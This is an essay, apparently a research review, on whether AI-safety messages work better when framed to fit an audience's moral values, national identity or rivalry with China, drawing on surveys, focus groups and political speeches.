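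## Do messages work better when they match an audience's values?

A campaigner can change the argument as well as the speaker. Someone who wants limits on advanced AI might talk to union members about wages and to churchgoers about human dignity, then ask both groups to support the same law. Hardly anyone has tested whether this works for AI, though it seems like common sense. Most of the evidence comes from studies that either link people's values to their opinions without showing them a message, or test messages without checking whose values they suit.

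### Two theories of fit

Cultural cognition theory, associated with the legal scholar Dan Kahan, holds that people's ideas about how society should work influence which dangers they take seriously. It measures two values, individualism and egalitarianism, which researchers have used to explain disagreements over gun control and global warming. Individualists think people should look after themselves without help or interference from society, so they are wary of government. Egalitarians want greater equality between groups that differ in race, gender, wealth or power. On this view, an individualist may resist even a well-supported warning about AI because the obvious remedy is more regulation.

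Moral reframing is meant to overcome that kind of resistance. It usually draws on moral foundations theory, which *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) summarizes. Liberals care most about preventing harm and being fair, while conservatives weigh those two values more equally with loyalty, authority and sanctity. In a 2013 experiment, Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer wrote an environmental message about purity instead of the usual harm, and it largely eliminated the difference between liberals' and conservatives' environmental attitudes.

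*When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (2025) contrasts two hypotheses about moral language that suits an audience. The persuasion hypothesis is that such language helps the audience accept an unwelcome conclusion, and the entrenchment hypothesis is that it only strengthens the views people already hold. A campaign that mistakes entrenchment for persuasion will take its supporters' approval as a sign that it is winning over opponents.

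Evidence from studies on other subjects can be modest. In *The Moral Debater* (2022), liberals and conservatives ranked three versions of computer-written arguments. One appealed to care and fairness, another to loyalty, authority and sanctity, and the third had no chosen moral focus. Conservatives ranked one of the two moral versions first 75 percent of the time, and liberals did so 63 percent of the time. Random ranking would put a moral version first 67 percent of the time. The mismatch between message and values was easier to see among liberals, who ranked the version about loyalty, authority and sanctity first only 23 percent of the time and last 40 percent of the time.

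In *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026), replacing words in liberal news headlines with synonyms had no detectable effect on conservative readers. Changing how the headlines presented the issue improved conservatives' judgments on all four measures related to trust, without putting off liberals. This suggests that campaigners have to change the argument as well as the vocabulary. But readers can trust a headline more without changing their minds about the policy behind it.

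### Which values go with which views of AI

In *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (2023), O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues applied Kahan's two values to AI and added two more, general risk aversion and skepticism of technology. In April and May 2021, they surveyed 3,524 American adults and 425 students in online master's programs at Georgia Tech. Most of the students worked in technical fields, but only about 12 percent worked directly in AI.

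Participants said whether they thought AI would benefit them and society, and whether they supported its use, its "careful management" and government regulation of it. They answered these questions about AI in general and about six uses: predictive policing, automated labor, medical diagnosis, self-driving cars, personalized content and autonomous weapons. The students answered about all six, and each member of the public answered about three.

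The researchers analyzed the public's answers with structural equation modeling. In this method, researchers specify which factors they think influence which others, and a computer estimates how strong each influence would have to be to produce the correlations in the survey. Here, they assumed that values and demographic traits influence how much people expect to benefit from AI, and that all of these influence support for using and governing it. To see how much the four values mattered, the researchers compared this model with one in which values had no influence on any of the answers. The table shows how much of the variation in people's answers each model explained.

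| Answer | With values | Without values |
|---|---|---|
| AI will benefit me | 27.4% | 13.4% |
| AI will benefit society | 26.2% | 11.0% |
| Support for using AI | 47.0% | 46.1% |
| Support for careful management | 23.5% | 9.0% |
| Support for government regulation | 20.1% | 8.4% |

Adding values to the model more than doubled the variation it explained in support for regulation. Values explained little additional variation in support for using AI, because people's expectations of benefit already accounted for most of what the model could explain.

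Individualists tended to support AI more, and people skeptical of technology tended to support it less. Egalitarians and risk-averse people also tended to support AI, although both groups usually distrust new technologies. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggest that egalitarians may have expected automated decisions to weaken unfair hierarchies.

Conservatives were less supportive than liberals of both the use of AI and government regulation of it. A campaigner would have found it easy to convince them that AI was dangerous, but hard to win their support for regulation. Their views on regulation may have changed since 2021. In a March 2025 survey by Pew Research Center (2025), Republicans were more likely than Democrats to trust the United States to regulate AI effectively. Donald Trump had just returned to office, so the difference may reflect who was in power more than lasting values.

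O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggest that their results can help people choose which values to emphasize in public outreach. But nobody in the study received a message tailored to their values, so it shows only that values and opinions are correlated. The researchers acknowledge that different assumptions about what influences what could produce the same correlations. Some of the correlation is also nearly circular, because one question used to measure skepticism of technology asked whether technology "has become dangerous and unmanageable". Someone who agrees with that is likely to be wary of AI too.

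Even if a value causes an opinion, it may be hard to predict which message will work. Suppose a campaigner tells egalitarians that AI worsens inequality. The message fits their values, but it contradicts the hopeful view of AI that many of them apparently held in 2021. They might find it especially persuasive, because it gives them a reason to change their minds that they care about, or they might not believe it.

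### FrameWorks' justice messages

FrameWorks Institute, a non-profit that advises advocates on language, randomly assigned people to messages about values. Its three online surveys covered 7,867 American adults between July 2022 and March 2023, but it didn't publish the results until May 2026. The messages were about bias rather than catastrophe, and described how AI can repeat the discrimination in its training data, for instance by sending more police to neighborhoods where officers have long made more arrests.

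Each participant either read one message for at least 30 seconds or read nothing, then answered questions. The first survey tested definitions of AI and metaphors on 1,557 people. The second tested moral values, appeals to responsibility and visions of a better future on 2,931 people. The third tested explanations, more metaphors and stories about a rigged system on 3,379 people. The table compares the messages in the FrameWorks Institute's main brief with others that FrameWorks tried in surveys or interviews but did not recommend.

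| Type of message | Recommended | Tested but not recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Values | Justice | Fairness, rights, collective or government responsibility |
| Metaphors | AI "echoes" and "amplifies" society's biases | AI shreds data and tapes it back together; AI as data mining, steroids, a telescope or a saw |
| Explanations | AI finds patterns in data, isn't conscious and depends on people at every stage | AI is already part of everyday life; people need rights over their data |
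| Issues | Concentrated power, and injustice shown through real examples | Visions of a better future |

FrameWorks published figures only for findings that supported its recommendations, so the messages in the last column did not necessarily fail. One of the larger effects came from a version of the echo metaphor in which AI echoes the interests of powerful people. Compared with the control group, it raised agreement that biased generative AI causes harm by 6.5 percent. The same metaphor without the reference to power raised agreement by 1.75 percent, which could be due to chance. The amplifier metaphor reduced the belief that AI is unbiased by about 4 percent.

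Some of these results may be flukes. The third survey alone compared 14 messages with a control group on several outcomes, and FrameWorks does not mention correcting for the number of tests.

The surveys also provide little evidence on whether matching an audience's values helps. The fairness, rights and justice messages shared much of their wording. All three said that companies put profit above the public interest, and that Black, Brown and low-income communities suffer most. None appealed to loyalty, sanctity, family or nation. About 40 percent of participants were Republicans or leaned Republican, but FrameWorks did not publish separate results for them, so Democrats could account for all of the justice message's effect. The surveys asked about support for policies too, but the published graphs cover only what people understood about AI.

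FrameWorks' recommended definition of AI could make it harder to warn people about extinction. In focus groups and interviews, some people who had said AI might "take over" seemed reassured after reading that it has no human awareness. FrameWorks counts this as a success because it regards fear of a takeover as a misconception that distracts people from bias, but someone who thinks the danger is real would call it false reassurance. The advice could reach well beyond AI specialists, because the FrameWorks Institute's toolkit based on the research, *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026), is meant for advocates in fields including education, health and housing.

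### A talk to national conservatives

In September 2025, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller spoke at the National Conservatism conference in Washington, which had about 1,200 registered attendees, including administration staff. He wanted the audience to support a global shutdown of work on artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He published the full text in *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (Miller, 2025) and said he had tried to start from the audience's beliefs and values.

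Miller argued that superintelligence would ruin five things national conservatives care about:

- **Survival.** AI that nobody can control could exterminate humanity.
- **Education.** AI tutors would teach children the secular, left-wing values of the San Francisco Bay Area.
- **Work.** Superintelligent systems would arrive like immigrants who never assimilate and would take every job, leaving families dependent on welfare.
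- **Marriage.** Young people would prefer artificial companions to husbands and wives.
- **Religion.** AI developers are building a false god.

Miller's talk raised survival first but spent relatively little time on it. He said many people seemed oddly unconcerned about extinction, so he spent most of the talk describing what would go wrong even if humanity survived. In moral foundations terms, he moved from harm to loyalty and sanctity, calling for AI developers to be treated as "traitors to our nation" and "apostates to our faith".

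Miller judged the talk fairly successful, citing good questions from the audience and interest from conservative media. That is encouraging, but nobody measured the audience's views before and after, and people who approach a speaker afterward are often the ones who liked the talk. Some of the other arguments may also have mattered more to the audience than others. In a January 2026 report by the Institute for Family Studies, 38 percent of parents who were registered voters worried about AI's effect on their children's job prospects, while 26 percent worried about passing on religious practice. National conservatives are probably more religious than the average parent, but arguments about work might still be easier to raise with them than arguments about false gods.

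The text of the talk was less well received on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. Kaj Sotala wrote that he had expected to welcome an appeal to conservatives, but found that this one demonized everyone associated with building AI, including much of the safety community. Miller had listed rationalists, a community closely tied to the forum, among the people who treat superintelligence as a god. Sotala feared that anyone persuaded by the talk would discount the people who knew most about technical safety and regulation.

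Miller replied that regulation and treaties were not enough, and that moral stigma was the main source of power available. He also said that technical safety research often gives companies an excuse to keep building. The disagreement is therefore about strategy as well as tone. Offending developers is part of a strategy to make AI development shameful, but a coalition that can write and enforce a law will need some of the people Miller attacked.

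Matched messages can also reach people they weren't written for, which the usual experiments don't test. In a survey, researchers can show one text to conservatives and another to liberals, but Miller's two audiences could read the same speech. An argument that gains support in one group may lose it in another, and a campaigner has to count both effects.

### Faith and work

Pope Leo XIV has made a gentler religious case, which Miller also cited. The pope said AI poses new challenges for "the defense of human dignity, justice, and labor", and he has urged people who build AI to make moral discernment a fundamental part of their work. He accepts that people will keep building AI and asks them to do it responsibly, so his argument suits safety standards. Miller's warning about a false god implies that they should stop, which suits a ban.

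In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) surveyed nearly 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, which opposes federal laws that would stop states from regulating AI. They showed respondents statements about AI, including one by the pope, without naming the speakers. Sixty percent of voters agreed with the pope's statement about moral discernment, the most for any statement. Republican senator Josh Hawley's charge that AI works against "the working man" and for a rich elite came second, with 44 percent agreeing. Investor Marc Andreessen's statement that developing AI is a moral obligation came last, with 32 percent agreeing and 31 percent disagreeing.

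These figures don't show that religion persuades people. Participants did not know they were reading the pope's words, and he asks for "justice, solidarity, and a genuine reverence for life", which few people would oppose. Hawley's statement is much harsher, so the gap between the two may reflect tone. To test the pope's influence, researchers could show Catholics and non-Catholics the same statement, crediting it to the pope for half of each group and to an unnamed ethicist for the other half.

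Hawley's appeal to workers also shows how hard it is to assign a value to one party. Labor is a traditional cause of the left, and Democrats worry more about AI and work. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 50 percent of employed Democrats and 32 percent of employed Republicans feared losing their job or some of their hours to AI. But Hawley spoke about AI and unemployment at the same conference as Miller. In Toscano and Stone's survey, 76 percent of voters wanted employers to report layoffs caused by AI, with strong support among both Trump and Harris voters. The same law can therefore draw support from the left as a matter of fairness and from the right as a way to protect breadwinners.

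### "Woke AI"

Some risk frames fit conservative values well but direct attention to a different danger. Hansen (2026), in *Woke AI is a big threat to free speech*, studied Fox News coverage of AI risks since ChatGPT's launch. Fox mainly presented the risks as a Chinese threat to the nation, as ideological overreach by the left, or as something individuals must handle for themselves. Hansen calls this a "red-techno scare", a modern form of anti-communism, and argues that it makes fewer government responses seem legitimate. She is a critic who favors a different way of discussing AI, but other research has found part of the same pattern. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) examined outlets in six countries and found that right-leaning ones warned of governments using AI to push a leftist agenda and threaten free speech.

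This frame can compete directly with other warnings. On *Fox & Friends* in December 2025, Dan Schneider of the Media Research Center (MRC), a conservative group that monitors the press, rejected predictions of mass layoffs. He said AI was more likely to strengthen the job market, but warned that many AI systems were already "excellent at censoring conservatives" (MRC Free Speech America, 2025). A viewer who trusted him would worry more about AI bias and less about losing a job.

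The remedies differ too. In *Reining in the censorship industrial complex in the age of AI*, Hageman describes her bill in Congress to let people sue officials who use AI to violate their right to free speech. Such a law might protect speech, but it would not require a company to test whether its systems could escape human control. Its supporters could reasonably see this as a success, since they did not set out to prevent loss of control.

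Elon Musk has tried to connect left-wing bias in AI with the danger of human extinction. A headline from AM 570 The Answer's *Musk issues woke AI warning* quotes him as saying that woke AI "may choose to end humanity". This gives people who dislike left-wing bias a reason to worry about extinction, but it also suggests that an AI with the politics they prefer would be safe. Developers can't reliably control what their systems do, and that problem would remain whatever politics they intended.

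Conservative media also differ on extinction risk. Fox interviewed Jacob Coxon after he left Anthropic, and he called for international cooperation in the interview. The Daily Wire's *Only a few people win from AI hysteria* dismissed him as a junior employee with no impressive technical background. Both outlets have conservative audiences, so knowing an audience's politics is not enough to predict which warnings it will hear.

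### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people AI safety messages that were matched or mismatched to their values. The closest large test used political messages that were not matched to their readers. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about AI and automation from a fictitious politician, while a control group read none. The pessimistic statement warned of lost jobs and promised to protect workers through a fair transition.

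The pessimistic statement increased demand for government action by 6.7 percentage points, while the optimistic one reduced it by 2.6. People responded more to the statement that went against their initial view of the technology. This seems to contradict Shen's earlier finding that messages work better when they match how people already think. One explanation is that someone who already expects mass layoffs can't become much more pessimistic, while an optimist hears something new.

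The result concerns beliefs rather than values, though, so it is not evidence against moral reframing. A reframed message is supposed to challenge what people believe while appealing to what they value. The result does suggest that telling people what they already think is a poor way to change their minds. None of the statements increased political engagement overall. Reading the optimistic or balanced statement made people about 3 points less willing to sign a petition. Across the whole sample, 43 percent said they intended to sign one, but only about 3 percent did so on the petition website.

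An experiment on matching would have to compare groups as well as messages. Suppose an argument from loyalty raises conservatives' support for safety tests by 6 points and liberals' by 2, while an argument from fairness does the reverse. Each message has an average effect of 4 points, so a test that compared only the averages would find no difference between them. But support would rise 4 points more among people who read the message that suited their values than among people who read the other one, and that difference is the benefit of matching.

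The study would not need to be very large. If answers on a 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 25 points, about 1,200 readers split evenly between matched and mismatched messages would give researchers roughly an 80 percent chance of detecting a 4-point benefit. They would need to measure values before anyone read about AI and propose the same remedy in both messages. They could also show each group the message meant for the other, to see whether it offends people as Miller's talk did.

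Matching a message to an audience's values may add little on policies where the parties already agree. In a University of Maryland survey, participants considered arguments for and against a treaty banning autonomous weapons, including that the weapons could get out of control. Seventy-five percent of Republicans and 77 percent of Democrats favored the treaty. According to ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse*, an Annenberg survey likewise found almost no gap between the parties on whether the government had done too little to regulate AI. Matching could help more on questions that divide the parties, such as whether to pause AI development.

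## How do national identities change which message works?

Campaigners can also appeal to what people think their country stands for. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim use the term "sociotechnical imaginary" for a nation's shared picture of the good society it hopes to build through science and technology. They developed the idea by comparing nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. American officials presented it as a dangerous force that a responsible government would contain, while South Korean officials presented it as a means of national development. Americans would probably have heard a warning about unsafe reactors as a charge that the government was failing at its job, but South Koreans could have heard it as opposition to progress.

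*Talking AI into Being* (Bareis and Katzenbach, 2022) compares the AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments began in much the same way, by presenting AI as unstoppable, hugely disruptive and the object of international competition, but the futures they then promised differed with each country's politics, economy and culture. The shared opening is a problem for anyone who wants to halt AI development, because framing AI as unstoppable leaves out the option of a halt, just as the news coverage Entman described left out negotiation with Iraq.

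### What governments say

The British government connects AI with public services and economic growth. In January 2025, Prime Minister Keir Starmer announced a plan to make the country a global leader in AI. The Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK Thinks About AI* (2025) supports the plan. Starmer also said Britain should make AI rather than just take it from others, which added independence to the message.

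European Union officials talk more about rights and trust. The AI Act aims to protect fundamental rights and promote "trustworthy" AI, on the theory that people will use the technology more if they trust it. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) describe the European model as one of precaution, public authority and international cooperation.

China's model has been described as state-led development combined with centralized political control. The Chinese government's 2023 rules on generative AI give equal importance to development and security. The Chinese word for security, *anquan*, also means safety, so it can cover a faulty system, a cyberattack or a threat to political order. A Chinese researcher who calls for AI safety is therefore using the government's vocabulary, but officials can use the same word to justify censorship.

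Germany's 2018 strategy promoted "AI made in Germany" as a mark of quality, borrowing the reputation of German manufacturing. The country also has a history of acting on technological danger. After the 2011 Fukushima nuclear disaster in Japan and the protests that followed, the German government announced it would close all the country's nuclear plants. The Tony Blair Institute presents this as a mistake that raised electricity prices, and wants governments to prevent "Fukushima moments" for AI. A safety campaigner might instead see it as evidence that a single accident abroad can change policy in a country that is already worried.

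None of this shows what the public believes. A government chooses its story partly to attract investors and impress other governments, and voters may not share it.

### What the British public says

The Tony Blair Institute and Ipsos surveyed 3,727 adults in the United Kingdom in May and June 2025, and found that 39 percent saw AI as a risk to the economy, while 20 percent saw it as an opportunity. The institute wants faster adoption of AI, so it probably hoped for a different result.

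*The UK AI Compass* (Stone, 2026) is the fullest study of national feeling about AI. Daniel Stone runs Diffusion, a research organization that advises campaigners and politicians on how to win support for AI regulation. He says philanthropic funders paid for the study but had no influence on its findings. YouGov surveyed 2,911 adults between November 27 and December 19, 2025, including extra Black, Asian and marginal-seat respondents. The weighting excluded people who declined to give their ethnicity or education, leaving an effective sample of 2,774. Stone also led five online focus groups with 48 people in April 2026.

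The survey paired statements about policy and asked people to choose between them. In the pair on sovereignty, one statement was that relying on American technology companies made the UK "too dependent on foreign powers" and risked a loss of control over core technologies, and the other was that American AI tools would keep the country at the cutting edge. A little over two-thirds of people chose the first and about 15 percent chose the second, a gap of 53 percentage points in the study's chart and 54 in its text. The rest were unsure.

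That is a large majority, but people did not have to consider the cost or quality of British alternatives. The sovereignty statement also describes a problem without proposing a remedy, so someone who agrees with it could want strict rules for American companies, or public money for a British company that would face no new rules.

Sovereignty was also a less prominent concern when listed among 14 possible effects of AI. About 48 percent of people were extremely or very concerned that AI would make it harder for the UK to control its laws and digital systems, compared with 77 percent for fake photographs and videos and 58 percent for children's safety. Most people dislike dependence on America when a pollster raises it, but it isn't among their main worries about AI.

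The appeal of sovereignty also varies within Britain. According to Diffusion's *UK Compass*, the web version of the study, people from ethnic minorities were 10 to 14 points less protective than White respondents on several of these choices, including sovereignty. People in marginal seats were 8 points more protective on sovereignty than those in safe seats.

People in the focus groups objected to American AI for different reasons. Linda, a grandmother in Birmingham, thought its makers had built it with values that "may not be the same as ours". Nisha, a data analyst in the National Health Service (NHS), said she objected to "a particular approach to how technology and power work", which happened to be concentrated in California, rather than to America itself. A message about foreign values might suit Linda, while Nisha would probably prefer one about concentrated power. Overt patriotism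 can also put people off, and several participants disliked a message that opened with pride in British workers.

Public services are an equally uncertain guide to which message works. The NHS is one of Britain's most cherished institutions, and the Tony Blair Institute advises politicians to talk about benefits such as quicker medical appointments. But when Stone asked whether the NHS should share anonymized records with trusted researchers and companies to develop treatments, 41 percent said yes and 48 percent said no. Opponents also felt more strongly, with 27 percent strongly against and 11 percent strongly in favor. People on both sides could say they were protecting the health service, so a shared value doesn't determine which side wins.

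### America or China?

Stone also tested the sovereignty frame by randomly dividing survey respondents into three groups and asking how important it was for the UK to develop its own AI capabilities. One group saw only that question, another saw it with the words "rather than relying on technologies from the United States", and the third saw it with "before China does".

| Answer | No rival named | United States | China |
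|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely important | 25% | 34% | 32% |
| Very important | 28% | 29% | 23% |
| Total | 53% | 63% | 55% |

Naming the United States raised the total by 10 points, while naming China raised it by 2. With about 900 people in each group and the study's weighting, chance could produce a gap of about 7 points. The 10-point increase is therefore probably a real effect, but the 2-point increase could be due to chance.

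Stone says that mentioning China in the question polarizes people, because more of them chose "extremely important" but more also chose "not very important at all". The second increase was only from 7 to 10 percent, which could be chance. He also says that naming the wrong country "backfires" with some voters. Among people who voted Green in 2024, the total fell from 39 to 31 percent when the question mentioned China, but only about 50 of them would have seen each version, so the drop amounts to roughly four people. The result is more convincing for people planning to vote for Reform UK, a right-wing populist party. Mentioning China raised the share of them answering "extremely important" from 24 to 48 percent.

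The experiment does not isolate the effect of the country named, because the version naming the United States is about depending on a supplier, while the version naming China is about losing a race. People might respond just as strongly to "rather than relying on technologies from China", or just as weakly to "before the United States does". Stone would have needed to test both of these versions to show whether the country or the type of story made the difference.

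The question also measures support for British AI rather than for safety rules. Someone who thinks it is extremely important to build AI in Britain may want the government to build it quickly and regulate it lightly. The result is useful to a campaign for domestic computing capacity, but a campaign for safety testing would have to show that the same appeal increases support for tests.

### The value map

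Stone used the focus groups to investigate why sovereignty appeals to people. His method, hierarchical value mapping, comes from market research. An interviewer usually asks why something matters to a person, then why that answer matters, and so on until the person reaches a basic value. In Stone's study, the researchers instead drew the chains of reasoning from transcripts of group discussions, and found 282, or about six per participant.

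Each chain could have four levels:

1. Something concrete that the person mentioned, such as ChatGPT or the rich and powerful.
2. What that thing does, such as letting industry write the rules.
3. How the situation feels.
4. The value at stake.

Stone also sorted participants by whether they thought institutions could still do something about AI. He classed 13 people as "Activated", meaning they believed action was possible and worth demanding. Nine were "Resigned", because they thought it was too late or that industry had captured the system. The other 26 were "Mixed". He then looked at which ideas came mostly from Activated people and which from Resigned people.

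One of the two routes that stood out, which he calls the "Sovereignty Bridge", starts with the rich and powerful, "our books and music", or training data that leaves out "people like me". It then goes through industry writing the rules and a loss of sovereignty to the feeling "why don't we have our own?", and ends at "British values and sovereignty" and "visible institutional action". All of these ideas were more common among Activated participants.

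The other route, the "Resignation Sink", starts with AI in general, ChatGPT or robots doing surgery. It moves to "machines outrunning us" and being unable to tell what is real, and then to dread, exhaustion and giving up. It ends at "agency over my life", which participants mentioned only as something they were losing. These ideas were more common among Resigned participants. Stone concludes that campaigners should name a culprit before describing a harm, and avoid phrases such as "AI is taking your job" that make the technology the actor.

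The advice may be good, but the map cannot show that it works. Stone sorted people by whether they thought action was possible, and found more talk of powerful firms and sovereignty among those who did. Talking that way may have made them more hopeful. It is just as likely that people who already trust institutions to act tend to talk about rules, culprits and the nation, while those who have given up talk about machines nobody can stop. If so, a speech about British sovereignty will not make a resigned person more hopeful.

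Part of the pattern follows from how people were sorted. The Activated group consists of people who think institutional action is worth demanding, so "visible institutional action" was almost certain to appear on their side of the map and "giving up" on the other.

How the groups were recruited and run may explain some of the rest. Stone recruited four of them to match particular outlooks on AI, and the fifth from women in marginal seats who were thinking of leaving the Labour Party. People in a group discussion pick up subjects from one another, so the 48 participants' answers are closer to five conversations than to 48 independent interviews. Every group also discussed a message accusing AI companies of using creative work without permission, which probably helped bring "our books and music" into the discussion.

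Many of the map's links rest on little evidence, because a link needed to appear only three times and come from two people to be included. Stone led the discussions, did the coding and classified the participants himself, using an AI system to check the coding. He acknowledges that the result is an interpretation rather than a measurement. His summary of the map leaves out the Mixed group, although it made up more than half the sample and probably includes the people a campaign could most easily persuade.

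An experiment could test his advice with four versions of a warning about loss of control. One would name the companies responsible, one would say that British independence was at stake, one would do both, and one would do neither. All four would ask readers to email their member of Parliament about the same bill. If naming the companies worked equally well with and without the reference to Britain, the effect would come from identifying a culprit rather than from national identity. That seems quite possible, since anger at an identifiable wrongdoer was also linked to action in Social Change Lab's trial, which did not depend on patriotism.

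### Journeys and brains

Politicians and the public also seem to picture AI differently. The survey asked people to explain AI to a friend who knew little about it, and Stone coded the metaphors in 2,758 of their answers. He compared them with 465 metaphors from elite sources, including parliamentary debates, executives' statements and academic writing.

| Metaphor | Public | Elites |
|---|---|---|
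| Body or mind ("Computers trying to be human") | 23.8% | 5% |
| Machine or tool | 21.9% | 8% |
| Journey ("a path forward") | 2.3% | 25% |

Another 10.8 percent of the public described AI as mythical or out of science fiction, and 8.2 percent described it as fake. Images of war, which politicians often use, appeared in only 2.3 percent of answers. Stone concludes that a minister who talks about "charting a responsible course" is using language the public does not.

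Some of this gap probably comes from the task. People explaining AI to a friend need to compare it with something familiar, such as a brain or a calculator. A parliamentary debate is about what the country should do next, so metaphors of journeys and races are more natural. Members of the public might use them too if a researcher asked what the government should do about AI, and a minister explaining ChatGPT to a relative might well call it a brain.

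Stone's further claim, that the public sees AI as a question of power "first", has little support in the metaphors people used. Metaphors of power and hierarchy made up only 7.5 percent of the public's answers, and one of his examples, which compares AI to a "junior helper", doesn't express concern about who controls society. People did express worry about power in their answers to other questions in his survey.

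Stone thinks the machine metaphor is the most useful for campaigners, because people expect to be able to regulate a machine or switch it off. That expectation could weaken a warning about loss of control. One focus-group participant rejected the idea of runaway AI because "you can just turn it off". The mind metaphor makes it easier to imagine a system that resists, but it also reminds people of the conscious robots of science fiction. Stone did not test whether changing the metaphor changes support for regulation.

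### Seven countries compared

Lundgren and Tallberg, two Swedish political scientists, provide the best evidence on how publics differ between countries. In December 2025, they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, with at least 2,000 in each country.

The researchers used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between invented proposals whose features vary at random. This let them measure how much each feature affected people's choices. Each proposal for regulating AI aimed to strengthen either innovation or people's safety, was written by either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. Every participant compared nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare.

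People chose proposals aimed at safety about 56 percent of the time and those aimed at innovation about 44 percent, where 50 percent would mean the aim made no difference. This 12-point gap somewhat understates the preference, because both proposals had the same aim in about 43 percent of pairs. When one aimed at safety and the other at innovation, people chose safety roughly 60 percent of the time. The overall preferences for government over firms, and for international over national rules, were only about a quarter as large as the 12-point gap.

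The table also gives average agreement that AI requires regulation, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Country | AI requires regulation | Safety or innovation | Government or firms | International or national |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.59 | No clear preference | Government | National |
| United Kingdom | 5.54 | Safety | Government | International |
| United States | 5.40 | Safety | Government | No clear preference |
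| Germany | 5.30 | Safety | Government | International |
| Brazil | 5.28 | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
| South Africa | 5.07 | Safety | No clear preference | International |
| India | 4.77 | Safety, weakly | No clear preference | International |

People in China leaned toward safety, but not by enough to rule out chance. India's preference was also weak and depended on how the researchers weighted the sample. Online panels in India and South Africa included few people with little education, so the weighting relied heavily on those few.

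These preferences match some official positions better than others. Germans' choices fit the European Union's emphasis on safety, public authority and cooperation. Chinese participants favored government control at the national level, as their leaders do, though people in an authoritarian state may be wary of telling a pollster anything else. Americans preferred safety and government authority, while their government emphasizes innovation and leaves much of AI governance to the market. A campaigner who inferred Americans' values from their government's position would misjudge the audience.

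To explain the national differences, Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India may care more about economic growth, and that people in Brazil and South Africa may doubt that the state can manage a complex technology. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers proposed them after seeing the results, a weakness Ferree found in many accounts of cultural resonance. Seven countries are also too few to separate the effects of wealth, political system and the size of the AI industry.

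Attitudes to international cooperation also mattered within countries. Before the experiment, participants said whether their country should work with others on global problems even if this reduced its sovereignty. Those who agreed preferred international rules for AI to national ones, while those who disagreed had essentially no preference. People who value sovereignty may therefore be less hostile to a treaty than campaigners expect. Left-right ideology made little difference to any of the three preferences. The study did not test whether a message about cooperation would change anyone's mind.

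In the same month, one of the two studies found that most British people disliked depending on American technology, and the other found that they preferred international to national rules. A person can consistently hold both views, because relying on a foreign company gives Britain little control over an AI system, whereas an international agreement could give British inspectors access to one. Advocates of a treaty could therefore appeal to independence, as long as they explained which powers Britain would gain.

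Neither study compares AI safety frames across countries. Lundgren and Tallberg tested designs for regulation, but did not vary the benefits and risks they described to match different national stories. Battiston and colleagues showed people in the United States, Germany and Italy statements about AI and jobs, but did not tailor them to each country's identity. No experiment appears to have shown people in several countries the same safety warning framed in terms of rights, independence, development or public services, and tested whether each version works best in the countries where it should fit best.

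The gap in research is widest outside North America and Europe. Lundgren and Tallberg show which kinds of rules people in Brazil, China, India and South Africa prefer, but not which warnings they would believe or act on. Researchers could not simply translate a British or American message to find out. A Chinese version, for instance, would have to make clear which meaning of *anquan* was intended, or some participants might think the question was about censorship.

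## Does rivalry with China defeat the case for safety?

In the United States, a central argument against AI safety rules is that China will not wait for them. In this race frame, the problem is falling behind, the cause is restraint at home, and the remedy is speed. In 2025, Senator Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China was to outrace it in innovation, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which quotes him, argues that officials and AI companies use national security language to make regulation look like a handicap.

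People who frame AI as a rivalry with China can accept an extinction warning in full and still conclude that the United States should build the most powerful systems first, because China would use them worse. A true story about rogue agents may convince them that the danger is real without giving them a reason to slow down.

### From "global dominance" to "super intelligence"

President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens with the claim that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence", quoted in RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025). An executive order that November used similar words, according to the text in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order*. At a summit in India in February 2026, the president's science director, Michael Kratsios, rejected global governance in favor of "real AI sovereignty",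 as the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reports. He was also promoting American AI exports, so his idea of sovereignty differed from that of most British respondents, who objected to depending on American companies.

Another executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, June 2026), stated that America leads partly because "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". If a lack of rules produced the lead, any new rule threatens it.

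Trump went further in September, the day after Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slower pace. *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026) reports that he accepted a need for some regulation, blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces", and said that "whoever wins AI wins". He also suggested that winning would help address the risks, an argument that treats speed as a safety measure. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) quotes a similar remark by Vladimir Putin in 2017, that whoever leads in AI "will become the leader in the world".

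That month Trump also told Nvidia's chief executive, by phone during a conference, that "the whole thing is a hoax". He added that the people who don't want AI to succeed could include China, which casts critics of the industry as helping China. After Democrats won the midterm elections in November, he told CBS News that he didn't "mind guardrails" as long as they did not put the country in "a deep second position". He also claimed that China has none, according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*. In fact, China has had rules on generative AI since 2023.

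Days later, at a summit in Shenzhen, Trump opposed a kind of regulation that two reports word differently. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* has "robust regulation", while The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) has "globalist regulation". Opposing "globalist regulation" would leave room for strong American laws, but he went on to oppose "anything to control or stifle SI".

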